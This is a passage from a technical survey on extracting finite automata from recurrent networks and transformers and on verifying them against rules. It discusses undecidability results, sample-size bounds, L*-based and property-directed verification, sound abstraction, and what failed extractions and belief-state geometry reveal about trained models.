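The guarantees generally get stronger down the table. However, a random sample can be more informative than a check up to length n if most strings in use are longer than n, because the check doesn't cover them. Running the network on a single forbidden string that it accepts proves a violation without any of these guarantees.

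### No algorithm works for every network

No algorithm can decide, for every automaton and every idealised recurrent network that accepts or rejects strings, whether the two agree on all strings. This follows from the undecidability of the emptiness problem for these networks. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves a similar result for recurrent language models that compute with exact numbers and use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

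The proof uses a one-state, one-symbol automaton that continues with probability 1/2 at every step. A ReLU network can simulate any computer program, with one neuron that stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this neuron to the output so that the network continues with probability 1/2 while the neuron is at 0, and 2/3 when it reaches 1. The network and the automaton therefore agree on every string exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

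Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove that no algorithm can decide whether a DFA accepts any string to which such a network gives at least a chosen value. Checking whether a network gives a high value to any forbidden string is this same problem, with a DFA that accepts the forbidden strings. They leave open whether an algorithm can decide if the high-value strings are exactly those a given DFA accepts, but their result appears to rule this out too. The DFA in their proof accepts every string, so the proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether a network has any high-value strings. An algorithm for the open question could decide this by comparing the network's high-value strings with the language of a DFA that rejects everything.

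Comparing an automaton with a network can be hard even when the length of the strings is limited. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding whether a probabilistic DFA and a network agree on all strings up to length m can take time exponential in the size of the problem. But m adds only its number of digits to that size, so a limit of a billion adds 30 binary digits. If the alphabet has one symbol, there are only about a billion strings to check. Roughly speaking, no method is much faster in the worst case than running the network for a billion steps.

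They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether the two machines' probabilities differ by more than a given amount for some string within a length limit. This holds even for networks whose numbers need only two bits. But the network in this proof ignores its input and gives the same next-symbol probabilities at every step. All the difficulty comes from the automaton, which moves at random between states, so the proof does not apply to deterministic automata.

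A recurrent network with limited precision has finitely many possible vectors, so every question about it can be answered in principle, but there are far too many vectors to search. For hard-attention transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two of them accept the same language can require memory exponential in their size. The same check for two DFAs takes polynomial time. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check.

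### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose that the network breaks the rule on more than a fraction ε of the strings from some source. A random string from that source then obeys the rule with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent strings all obey it with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). To keep this below a chosen δ, it is enough that

m ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

With ε = δ = 0.0005, this comes to about 15,200 strings. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion strings without a failure, or five weeks of testing at 1,000 strings per second.

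Here δ is the chance that a network with an error rate above ε would pass the test. The chance that a network that has passed has an error rate above ε is different, because it also depends on how common such networks were before testing. The bound holds only for strings drawn from the same distribution as the sample, and the strings a system receives in use may be very different.

The same formula works for disagreements between the network and an automaton, so a random sample can replace an equivalence query. L* usually needs several such queries, and a wrong hypothesis could pass any of them by chance. For probabilistic automata, Mayr and colleagues therefore add i ln 2 / ε strings to the i-th sample, which limits the i-th test's error probability to δ/2ⁱ and the total to less than δ.

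Franz Mayr and Sergio Yovine applied this kind of learning to neural networks in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (2018). If the network's language is not regular, L* may never stop, so they limited the number of states and the length of the queries. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain what is left of the guarantee when the learner hits a limit and its last automaton disagrees with the network on k of the m sampled strings. If the true rate of disagreement were above ε, the probability of exactly k disagreements would be at most about C(m, k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings from m. Requiring this to be at most δ gives the bound

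ε = ln(C(m, k)/δ) / (m − k).

For example, if the automaton and the network disagree on 10 of 10,000 strings, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the bound at 99% confidence is 0.82%. With no disagreements, the bound would be 0.05%.

Suppose that the automaton has passed such a test, and that a parallel search shows it never breaks the rule. The automaton and the network then disagree on every string where the network breaks the rule, so the network breaks it on at most a fraction ε of strings. Checking the network's outputs on those m strings directly against the rule would give the same bound without an automaton. Extraction therefore does not strengthen the statistical guarantee, and its value has to come from finding or describing violations.

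Agarwal and colleagues propose verifying safety properties of language models by extracting an automaton and then applying their statistical test, including for proprietary models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. For these models too, the assurance would come from samples.

### Learning only the forbidden behaviour

Mayr and colleagues' on-the-fly method uses L* to learn only the set of strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids, instead of building an automaton for the whole network. The teacher answers each membership query by running the network on the string and checking the string against the rule. The rule can be any program, not just an automaton.

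If the learned automaton accepts nothing, the network probably breaks the rule on at most a fraction ε of strings. If it accepts any string, the network certainly breaks the rule, because L* makes a state accepting only when the table has a 1 for that state's own prefix. That 1 means the network accepted the prefix, which is a forbidden string, during a query.

When the network satisfies a rule, the method amounts to plain sampling. L* queries the empty string and each single symbol, finds no violations, and builds an automaton that rejects every string. The equivalence query then draws random strings to look for a violation. If the network breaks the rule, the first violation comes from either these short strings or the random sample. L* starts learning only after that, so it contributes a description of the violations.

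In one test, a network trained on strings with one kind of bracket classified all 50,000 test strings correctly. Extracting an automaton from it took 3 to 12 seconds on average, depending on ε and δ. For two rules that the network broke, the on-the-fly method found a first violation in under a second on average.

A second network, trained on two kinds of bracket, was right on 99.6% of test strings. Mayr and colleagues checked it against the definition of balanced brackets five times, with ε = δ = 0.005. One run found a violation. The other four found none, and the reported times imply that each finished in about a hundredth of a second. Both outcomes are consistent with the guarantee, because a network can break a rule and still have an error rate below 0.5%.

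Another experiment used a network that flags abnormal logs from a distributed file system. On a balanced test set of 33,600 logs, the network never classified an abnormal log as normal. Of the 29 symbols that can occur in a log, 12 had appeared only in abnormal logs, so the researchers checked whether the network ever classified a log containing one of these 12 as normal. In every run, they found logs that it did. The learned automaton described this class of errors, which the test set had missed.

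Extracting an automaton before checking a rule can raise false alarms. The on-the-fly method found no violation of a braking rule in a network that had learned the behaviour of a cruise controller, but five of the automata extracted from the same network broke the rule. The researchers then generated 2 million sequences to look for a real violation among those the automata suggested, and found none.

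### Letting the rule guide the extraction

*Property-directed verification*, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses the extracted automaton to find violations while L* is still building it:

1. L* proposes a hypothesis, and a parallel search compares it with the requirement automaton.
2. If the search finds a violation, the network runs on that string. If the network accepts it, the procedure reports a real violation. Otherwise, the string shows that the hypothesis is wrong, and L* uses it as a counterexample.
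3. If the search finds nothing, the procedure draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. If there is one, L* uses it to improve the hypothesis. If not, the verdict is "satisfied".

In the office example, the first search finds the counterexample r s, which leads L* to a three-state automaton identical to the requirement. The next search finds nothing, so the procedure tries random logs, and the first one on which the network and the automaton disagree might have 100 actions. With this counterexample, L* builds the correct four-state automaton, and the next search returns a r s. Plain sampling would have reported the 100-action log, and it is much harder to see what went wrong in a log that long.

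The "satisfied" verdict has the same statistical guarantee as plain sampling. By that point, the hypothesis accepts only permitted strings, so it rejects any forbidden string that the network accepts. The random test in step 3 bounds the probability of such strings.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTM networks on random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols. They derived 138 requirements by turning some of the DFAs' rejecting states into accepting ones, and checked each requirement in three ways, with a limit of ten minutes per check:

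| Method | Requirements with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extracting a full automaton, then checking it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting a full automaton first did badly because most of the effort went into details irrelevant to the requirement. The final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for property-directed verification. Most of the violations that property-directed verification found also extended to families of repeating faults, which plain sampling does not reveal.

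Plain sampling found violations of more requirements, and the difference in time is partly due to how the researchers chose the sample sizes. For plain sampling they used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) strings, where γ corresponds to δ. With both parameters at 0.0005, this is about 16.6 million strings. The runs averaged 286,063 queries, so at most two of the 138 can have drawn that many strings. Most of the 16 runs that found no violation therefore presumably continued until the time limit, and those runs alone would account for 60 to 70 of the 92 seconds.

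The property-directed method used the formula that gives the smaller sample, about 16,600 strings for the first test. Hoeffding's inequality is for estimating a failure rate of any size. When a single failure ends the test, the smaller sample is enough. Plain sampling would have been much faster with the smaller sample, though it might also have found fewer violations.

The algorithm printed in the 2020 preprint swaps ε and γ. This made no difference in the experiments, where the two were equal, but it could mislead anyone who chose different values. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.05, the printed version gives a sample size of about 2,000 strings, while even the smaller formula gives about 30,000. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, corrected the algorithm but left the swap in the proof.

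The 2022 version also compares three ways to choose the strings in step 3, with a limit of 300 seconds:

| Source of strings | Violations found | Average time | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 94 | 89 seconds | 14,647 |
| Random strings from the current hypothesis | 109 | 38 seconds | 12,857 |
| A search guided by the network's output | 30 | 177 seconds | 34,260 |

Drawing strings from the hypothesis found the most violations, but it weakens the "satisfied" verdict. The guarantee assumes independent strings from one fixed source. Here the source changes with every hypothesis, and the researchers also adjusted the generator to avoid repeating strings, so finding no violations no longer bounds the error rate on ordinary random strings. The bound also does not apply to the guided search, which is not a random sample.

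A hypothesis can be useful even when it is inaccurate. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained seven networks on records of who met whom in places such as schools and hospitals. Each network had to recognise sequences of people through which an infection could have passed, with every meeting later than the one before. The property they checked was weaker, requiring only that each consecutive pair had met at some point. Property-directed verification found a violation in every network in 0.41 seconds on average, and each violation involved just two people. The hypotheses had only two states, far too few to describe these networks, but they still led to sequences that violated the property. Plain sampling took about as long, 0.48 seconds, but its violations averaged 13 people. Extracting a full automaton before checking the property took almost 11 minutes.

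The method can also check whether small edits change the network's verdict, because the strings within a fixed number of edits of a given string form a regular language. Khmelnitsky and colleagues inserted up to five copies of a neutral symbol into sequences from a communication protocol and an online shop. In the office example, this would mean adding up to five n's to a log. The check found no change in the networks' verdicts, again with a statistical guarantee.

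### Checking every string up to a fixed length

Running the network on every string up to some length establishes with certainty how it behaves on those strings. A recurrent network can continue from the vector it computed for all but the last symbol of a string, so each new string takes only one step. With an alphabet of four symbols and a million steps per second, checking all strings of up to 12 symbols takes 22 seconds, and checking up to 20 symbols takes 17 days.

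A long exhaustive check may give only a weak bound on the overall error rate. Suppose a log ends with probability 0.1 before each action, including the first. About 11% of logs are then longer than 20 actions, so after 17 days of testing every log up to that length, the network could still be wrong on 11% of logs. A random sample of 28 logs with no failures gives the same bound with 95% confidence. The exhaustive check is worth doing when the system never receives longer strings, or when a single failure on a short string would be unacceptable.

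A verifier can *unroll* a recurrent network by placing n copies of its step function in a row. This turns n steps of the network into one feedforward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers. The verifier can then use a tool for feedforward networks to analyse all strings of length n at once. According to Khmelnitsky and colleagues, Akintunde and others (2019) used such a reduction to verify agents controlled by recurrent networks. Their method is automatic and exact but covers only requirements that depend on a bounded number of steps.

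This can be faster than running every string, but not always. Bollig gives a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given range. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that counts how many of the formula's conditions an input satisfies. The count can reach its maximum exactly when the formula has a solution, and there is no known efficient algorithm for deciding whether a formula has one.

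### Sound abstraction

An automaton can cover strings of every length by including everything the network might do. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) defines this kind of automaton, called a *sound abstraction*, for systems with continuous states. The abstraction divides the states into finitely many regions. For every run of the system, meaning a sequence of states it can produce, the abstraction must contain a path through the corresponding regions. If every path meets a requirement, every run does too, because a run that broke the requirement would have a path that also broke it.

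The automata that Omlin and Giles extracted with a grid are not sound in this sense, because they record only where the first vector to reach a cell goes next. A sound abstraction needs a move to every cell that any vector in the current cell could reach, so it may have several moves on the same symbol.

A network with a single number h as its state shows how this works. It starts at h = 0, reads a symbol x that is either 0 or 1, and updates its state to

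h′ = 0.5h + x.

It accepts if h is at least 1 at the end. The state always stays below 2, because if h is less than 2, then 0.5h + 1 is also less than 2. Two cells therefore cover every state the network can reach:

| Cell | Possible values after 0 | Possible values after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ h < 1 (reject) | 0 ≤ h′ < 0.5 | 1 ≤ h′ < 1.5 |
| 1 ≤ h < 2 (accept) | 0.5 ≤ h′ < 1 | 1.5 ≤ h′ < 2 |

A 0 always leads to the rejecting cell and a 1 always leads to the accepting cell. The result is a two-state DFA that accepts exactly the strings ending in 1. It matches the network on strings of every length, although the network can reach infinitely many values of h. Four short calculations prove this match without running the network on any strings.

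Now suppose the bound on h is slightly looser and the accepting cell includes the value 2. Reading a 0 takes the values in this cell to between 0.5 and 1, and h′ = 1 is accepting. The abstraction therefore needs an extra move from the accepting cell to itself on 0, so it includes an accepting path for the string 10. This is a false alarm, since the network reaches h = 0.5 on this string and rejects it.

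Smaller cells do not solve the problem. Splitting the accepting cell at 1.5, 1.75 and so on stops the string 10 from causing a false alarm, but a string with more 1s still causes one, because a longer run of 1s leads to the last cell, which contains 2. Removing the false alarm requires a proof that h never reaches 2.

That proof is valid only for exact arithmetic. After n 1s, the exact value of h is 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ. With standard 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds h up to exactly 2 at the 25th 1 in a row. If the next symbol is 0, h becomes 1 and the network accepts a string that ends in 0. The looser bound raised a false alarm about the ideal network, but the program can make this error. A sound abstraction of a deployed network therefore has to allow for rounding.

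### Bounds for larger networks

In the example, the set of possible next values was easy to calculate. For a network with many neurons, a verifier usually has to use a larger set that is certain to contain all the possible values. The simplest approach is to track a lower and an upper bound for each neuron separately, which loses the relationships between neurons. If two neurons always hold the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their separate bounds allow anything from −1 to 1.

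ReLU causes a further loss of precision when its input can be either negative or positive. If the input lies between −1 and 3, a common method bounds the output from above by a straight line that rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, this line allows an output of up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Splitting the range at zero removes this error, because ReLU is a straight line on each side.

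In a recurrent network, the bounds after one step are the starting point for the next, so these errors can accumulate. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) reduces them by splitting ranges that cross zero. Each split can double the number of cases, so the method splits only at the time steps that contribute most to the result. On two sets of image data, it verified more inputs than the same kind of bounds without splitting, but took longer. The proofs show that small changes to a particular input do not alter the network's answer, but they do not cover strings of every length.

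An automaton would let a verifier use such bounds for strings of every length. Each move requires bounds for only one step, starting from a whole cell, so the errors do not build up from one calculation to the next. Instead, they add extra moves to the automaton, each of which can cause false alarms. Loose bounds also make more cells seem reachable, so the automaton grows.

A verifier can avoid dividing the space into cells by finding an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no symbol can make false, such as h < 2 in the example. Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe work by Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), who use invariants to reduce the verification of recurrent networks to that of feedforward ones. This avoids the growth that comes with unrolling, although they too verify each property over a fixed time interval. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as largely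 out of reach of formal verification, despite a decade of practical progress on feedforward networks.

### Exact translation

An automaton can describe a feedforward ReLU network exactly, without sampling or bounding. In *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022) translate the network into an automaton that reads the binary digits of all the network's inputs and outputs in parallel. It accepts if the outputs are the ones the network computes from those inputs. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so they use a Büchi automaton, which reads infinite strings and accepts if it can visit accepting states infinitely often.

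This automaton is built from smaller ones for the operations inside a neuron. ReLU needs only a small, fixed number of states, because the output must equal the input if the input's sign is plus and must be zero if it is minus. Addition and multiplication by a weight need more states to keep track of carries. Combining the smaller automata within each neuron and then across layers gives an automaton for the whole network.

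To verify a requirement, one combines this automaton with others that accept only the inputs of interest and the forbidden outputs. If the resulting automaton accepts nothing, no such input leads to a forbidden output. Checking this takes time proportional to the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network, measured by the digits in its weights. Sälzer and colleagues explain that some exponential growth is unavoidable unless P = NP, that is, unless all NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms. They call their approach "conceptual rather than practical".

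One step of a recurrent ReLU network is a feedforward computation, so the translation for feedforward networks could describe it exactly. Joining n copies of the resulting automaton would cover n steps, but if each copy has S states, the combined automaton could have up to Sⁿ states. No such construction can settle every question about strings of unlimited length, because the emptiness problem (whether a network accepts any string at all) is undecidable for these networks.

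This translation does not apply to LSTM and GRU networks because they use the sigmoid and tanh functions, which involve exponentials. Bollig presents a proof that deciding general statements about feedforward networks with these functions is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and exponentials. The problem was still open when Bollig's notes appeared in April 2026.

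## What does a failed extraction show about the network?

An extraction can fail by running out of time, by returning an automaton that often disagrees with the network, or by producing thousands of states for a rule that needs a dozen. Sometimes the network is at fault, and sometimes the method is. It is also possible that the network works correctly but no small automaton can describe it. These causes call for different tests:

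| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The network learned the wrong rule | Compare the network's verdicts on the counterexamples with the intended rule |
| It learned a rule with no small automaton | Check whether successive automata grow in a regular pattern, and whether a small one is enough for strings of limited depth or length |
| Its verdicts near a boundary are unstable | Check whether its scores on the counterexamples are close to the threshold, then move the threshold and repeat |
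| Its state is continuous | Divide its vectors more finely to see whether the number of states levels off, then try a weighted automaton with few states |
| The method ran out of time or used a poor state abstraction | Try another method on the same network, and the same method on a network that matches a known small automaton |

### Failures that exposed the network

The email network that Weiss and colleagues trained classified every training and test string correctly but still accepted the invalid address 25.net. A DFA for their definition of an email address needs only 13 states, so extraction should have been easy. Of the seven counterexamples they list, L*'s hypothesis misclassified four, such as @@y.net, which the network classified correctly. The network misclassified the other three, 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net.

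L* produced its 134-state automaton after 178 seconds, and the next revision took the rest of the 400 seconds. The automaton agreed with the network only about as often as chance, but its size still shows that the network cannot have learned the 13-state rule, because L* never produces more states than an exact automaton for the network needs. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA could represent what the network did learn.

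The automaton that Weiss and colleagues extracted from their GRU bracket network grew for two reasons. Seven counterexamples, each nested one level deeper than the last, made it grow even though the network classified them all correctly. The next counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network accepted despite its perfect training score. After that, the automaton no longer described balanced brackets up to any fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data.

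### Regular growth and scattered exceptions

If the extracted automata keep growing in a consistent pattern, the network may have learned a rule that no finite automaton can express. In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues extracted a series of DFAs from a language model trained on aⁿbⁿ. The DFAs were correct up to n = 20 when time ran out. Finding each counterexample took less than five seconds, but the last three revisions of the automaton took 46, 54 and 63 seconds. The automata already followed the right pattern, and L* was using the time to extend them to longer strings.

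Scattered exceptions also make an exact automaton large, but the extra states follow no pattern. Suppose the office assistant's network gives the wrong verdict on 1,000 unrelated logs of 30 actions and follows the approval rule on all others. There are about 10¹⁸ logs of that length, so random testing would almost certainly show perfect agreement with the three-state requirement automaton. But an exact DFA has to recognise all 1,000 exceptions, which takes roughly 20,000 extra states.

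If the network's scores on these exceptions are all close to its threshold, such as 0.49 or 0.51, the boundary is the likely cause. One can then leave out all strings with scores in that range and check whether a small automaton fits the rest. If the scores on the exceptions are far from the threshold, the network has learned a different rule.

The threshold matters even more for a language model, because it determines which strings count as accepted. Weiss and colleagues used 0.1 for aⁿbⁿ and 0.01 for a language with three kinds of bracket. A permitted symbol with a probability of 0.05 would be removed from the language at 0.1 but kept at 0.01.

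### Separating the method from the network

Running two extraction methods on the same network can show that a failure came from one of the methods. Weiss and colleagues also applied k-means clustering, with up to 100 clusters, to their bracket networks. The best automata only roughly followed the rule to depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings. L* had reached depth 8 on the same networks, so clustering had missed structure that was there.

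Allowing more time for extraction helps to rule out the possibility that it failed because the method was slow. When Weiss and colleagues raised their limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds, the automata for their smaller LSTMs grew from 116 to 810 states on average, but agreement with the network on long strings rose only from 85% to 90%. These networks classified 74% of test strings correctly, so they had not learned their ten-state target languages.

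A better comparison holds the target languages constant. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs of three sizes on the same ten languages, each with ten states and three symbols, and gave every extraction about 30 seconds:

| Dimensions per layer | Network's test accuracy | States in the extracted automaton | Agreement on strings of length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% |
| 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% |
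| 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |

Extraction was hardest from the smallest networks, even though their vectors have the fewest dimensions to divide. The extracted automata had extra states because the networks had learned imperfectly, not because of the networks' size.

### Markovian Circuit Tracing

X's *Markovian Circuit Tracing* uses data whose true states are known in advance and varies how easy those states are to infer. The data come from *hidden Markov models*, which have states that an observer cannot see. At each step, the model emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on its current state, then moves at random to a next state. X used four hidden states and six symbols. The probabilities of moving between states were the same in the easy, medium and hard settings, but the symbols were weaker evidence of the state in the harder ones. The first state emitted its most common symbol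 78% of the time in the easy setting, 45% in the medium setting and 24% in the hard one.

X trained five two-layer transformers in each setting, grouped their internal vectors into four clusters, and matched the clusters to the true states using labelled data. X then counted how often one cluster followed another, and measured the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and the recovered ones. Lower values are better:

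| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, states shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

Extraction succeeded in the easy setting, but it worked almost as well on an untrained transformer, whose vectors still reflect the most recent input symbols. The success is therefore not evidence that training created the states. Training clearly helped only in the medium setting, where it improved the result by 0.049. In the hard setting, the recovered transitions were no better than random ones.

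A second set of transition probabilities produced the same decline, with errors of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466. Replacing the vectors with sparse autoencoder features did not help either, and increased the errors in the medium and hard settings.

X also ran the swap test on the trained transformers, along with *forcing*, the test that replaces a vector with a chosen state's average. The forcing scores compare the output with the true symbol probabilities for that state:

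| Intervention (KL divergence) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| No forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Forcing with the chosen state's average | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Forcing with another state's average | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium settings, the choice of cluster clearly affected the output. In the hard setting, forcing with the wrong state's average worked about as well as forcing with the right one.

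X suggests that the transformers in the hard setting may represent their predictions smoothly, without four separate regions. But they may instead have learned nothing about the hidden states. Training stopped once a model's average loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). The symbol and transition probabilities in X imply that even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats over knowing how common each symbol is. A model that predicted from symbol frequencies alone could therefore have met the stopping rule. The average loss in the hard setting was 0.0190 nats above the best possible, which is about the maximum for such a model. Training the models for longer, with a much stricter stopping rule, would help to separate the two explanations.

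### When the right state is continuous

A network can optimally predict a source with finitely many states without having finitely many states itself. The source's state is hidden, so the network has to infer it from the symbols. It does best by tracking a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each hidden state given everything read so far, and there can be infinitely many belief states.

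Suppose the office assistant runs in one of two modes for a whole log, each equally likely at first. At each step it either asks for approval (a) or does something neutral (n). In the careful mode it asks 60% of the time, and in the careless mode 40%. Each a multiplies the odds that the mode is careful by 3/2, and each n multiplies them by 2/3. When a log has three more a's than n's, the odds are (3/2)³, or about 3.4 to 1. The difference between the two counts can be any whole number, so there are infinitely many belief states, each with its own prediction for the next action. A DFA with probabilities has only finitely many states, so it can't reproduce all these predictions exactly.

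A weighted automaton needs only two states to do so, one for each mode. Its running vector, rescaled to sum to 1, is the belief state. In general, let b be a row vector of beliefs, and let T(x) contain the probabilities that the source emits x and moves from one given state to another. After the symbol x, the new belief is

b′ = b T(x) / (the sum of the entries of b T(x)).

The matrices T(x) correspond to the weighted automaton's matrices M(σ), so fitting a weighted automaton can help identify why ordinary extraction keeps adding states. If a weighted automaton with few states fits well, the network may be tracking beliefs about a small source. Otherwise, its behaviour is more complicated.

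Even when the number of belief states is finite, it can be larger than the number of hidden states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. The source has three hidden states, but an observer who does not know where the cycle started needs seven belief states. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the outset and when the observer knows that the random bit is next, but these are different belief states because the predictions for later symbols differ. Someone who looked for three clusters, one for each hidden state, would merge histories that should stay separate.

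Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different three-state source, whose belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They then used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the transformer's 64-dimensional vectors, and the predicted points closely reproduced the fractal. The fit improved gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input. K-means would divide these vectors into a finite set of clusters with arbitrary boundaries.

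Another experiment shows that an extraction can miss a finite machine if it uses the wrong vectors. The source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. The regression recovered its 36 belief states well from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95), while differences in next-symbol probabilities accounted for them much less well (R² = 0.31). Adriaensen and Maene's extraction used only the vectors just before the output, where the differences between such states may already be lost.

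Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformers use the beliefs to make predictions, so these results do not establish that they do. A regression can also succeed when the network has learned nothing. In X's experiments, it recovered the correct beliefs almost as well from untrained transformers as from trained ones. The improvement during training makes this explanation less likely for Shai and colleagues' fractal. Failing to find this geometry does not prove that a network predicts badly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the 36-state source perfectly, although a linear regression could not recover its beliefs.

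Later papers develop the idea. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) studies how transformers update beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that histories with nearby belief vectors must lead to similar predictions, so an automaton that merges them may still be a good approximation. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines a task like the two-mode example, in which an ideal predictor needs only running totals of the evidence for each hidden cause. The sources in Shai and colleagues' experiments all had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols. For board games or natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full set of beliefs to need more dimensions than a transformer's vectors have, so the transformer could hold only a compressed version of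 them.

### Comparing equivalent histories

Vafa and colleagues check whether a model has the right states without extracting an automaton. They compare how the model and a known DFA treat pairs of histories. Their *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same DFA state and looks for a continuation that the model accepts after only one of them, which is an error. Their *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model is right about the continuations that the DFA accepts after only one of them. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every symbol a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

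They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The correct state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so the DFA has about 21 million states. L* would have little chance of finishing even on a perfect model, whereas the pairwise tests need only a sample of states. In the table, recall is the share of separating continuations that the model gets right, and 1 is a perfect score:

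| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks could tell different situations apart, but it treated equivalent histories differently half the time. An exact automaton for it would need more states than the map requires. An untrained transformer scored zero on both tests, so the partial success here came from training.

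Vafa and colleagues tested whether scattered mistakes could explain the failures by adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate as this model's. They reconstructed a street map from each set of routes. The map from the model's routes had streets running in impossible directions, while the map from the corrupted routes was much closer to the real one. The errors also affected navigation. When random legal turns replaced 10% of the turns proposed by the model trained on shortest paths, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced.

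Some of the compression failure may be due to too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one and got a compression score of 0.65, though on a slightly different measure. They argue that ordinary training does not push a transformer to merge equivalent histories, because attention can look up earlier symbols at any point. Also training the transformer to predict its own next internal vector raised the score to 0.71.

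Teoh and colleagues trained the network to predict several symbols ahead and got a score of 0.64, which was no improvement. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that this kind of training improves compression on the Manhattan data, but it defines the score differently, so the two results may not conflict.

A model may also group histories consistently, but into different states from the intended ones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave every state a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few examples, and checked whether it labelled other histories according to their state. For Othello, a transformer pretrained on 20 million games was no more consistent at giving equivalent histories the same label than one trained from scratch (0.703 against 0.708),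 and it was worse at giving different boards different labels (0.624 against 0.843). The pretrained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. Extracting one state per board would fail on such a model, but extracting one state for each of these coarser groups might succeed.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that tests like these depend on the choice of probability threshold. They avoid using a threshold by checking whether the model's most probable chess move is legal. In their tests, an opponent plays legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply most likely. A model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent, compared with 17% when the opponent played the model's most probable legal moves. Each of the 24 models made at least one illegal move.

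Balogh and Jelasity also trained a simple classifier to read the board position from each model's vectors. If the model relied on that position to choose its moves, an opponent that made the classifier as wrong as possible should have caused many errors. Against the model trained on ten million random games, this opponent caused an illegal move in only 54% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. They conclude that in most of the models the decoded position plays no causal role in predictions. States extracted from a network's vectors may also play no causal role in its output, even if they have sensible names.

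### What one can infer

The firmest conclusions from a failed extraction come from its queries to the network. If a network trained to recognise email addresses accepts 25.net, it has made a mistake, even if the extracted automaton describes the network poorly. An exact DFA needs at least as many states as L* separated, but a much smaller automaton may agree with the network on nearly all the inputs the network receives. A three-state automaton that disagreed with the network on only 1,000 of 10¹⁸ logs, for example, would be enough for most purposes.

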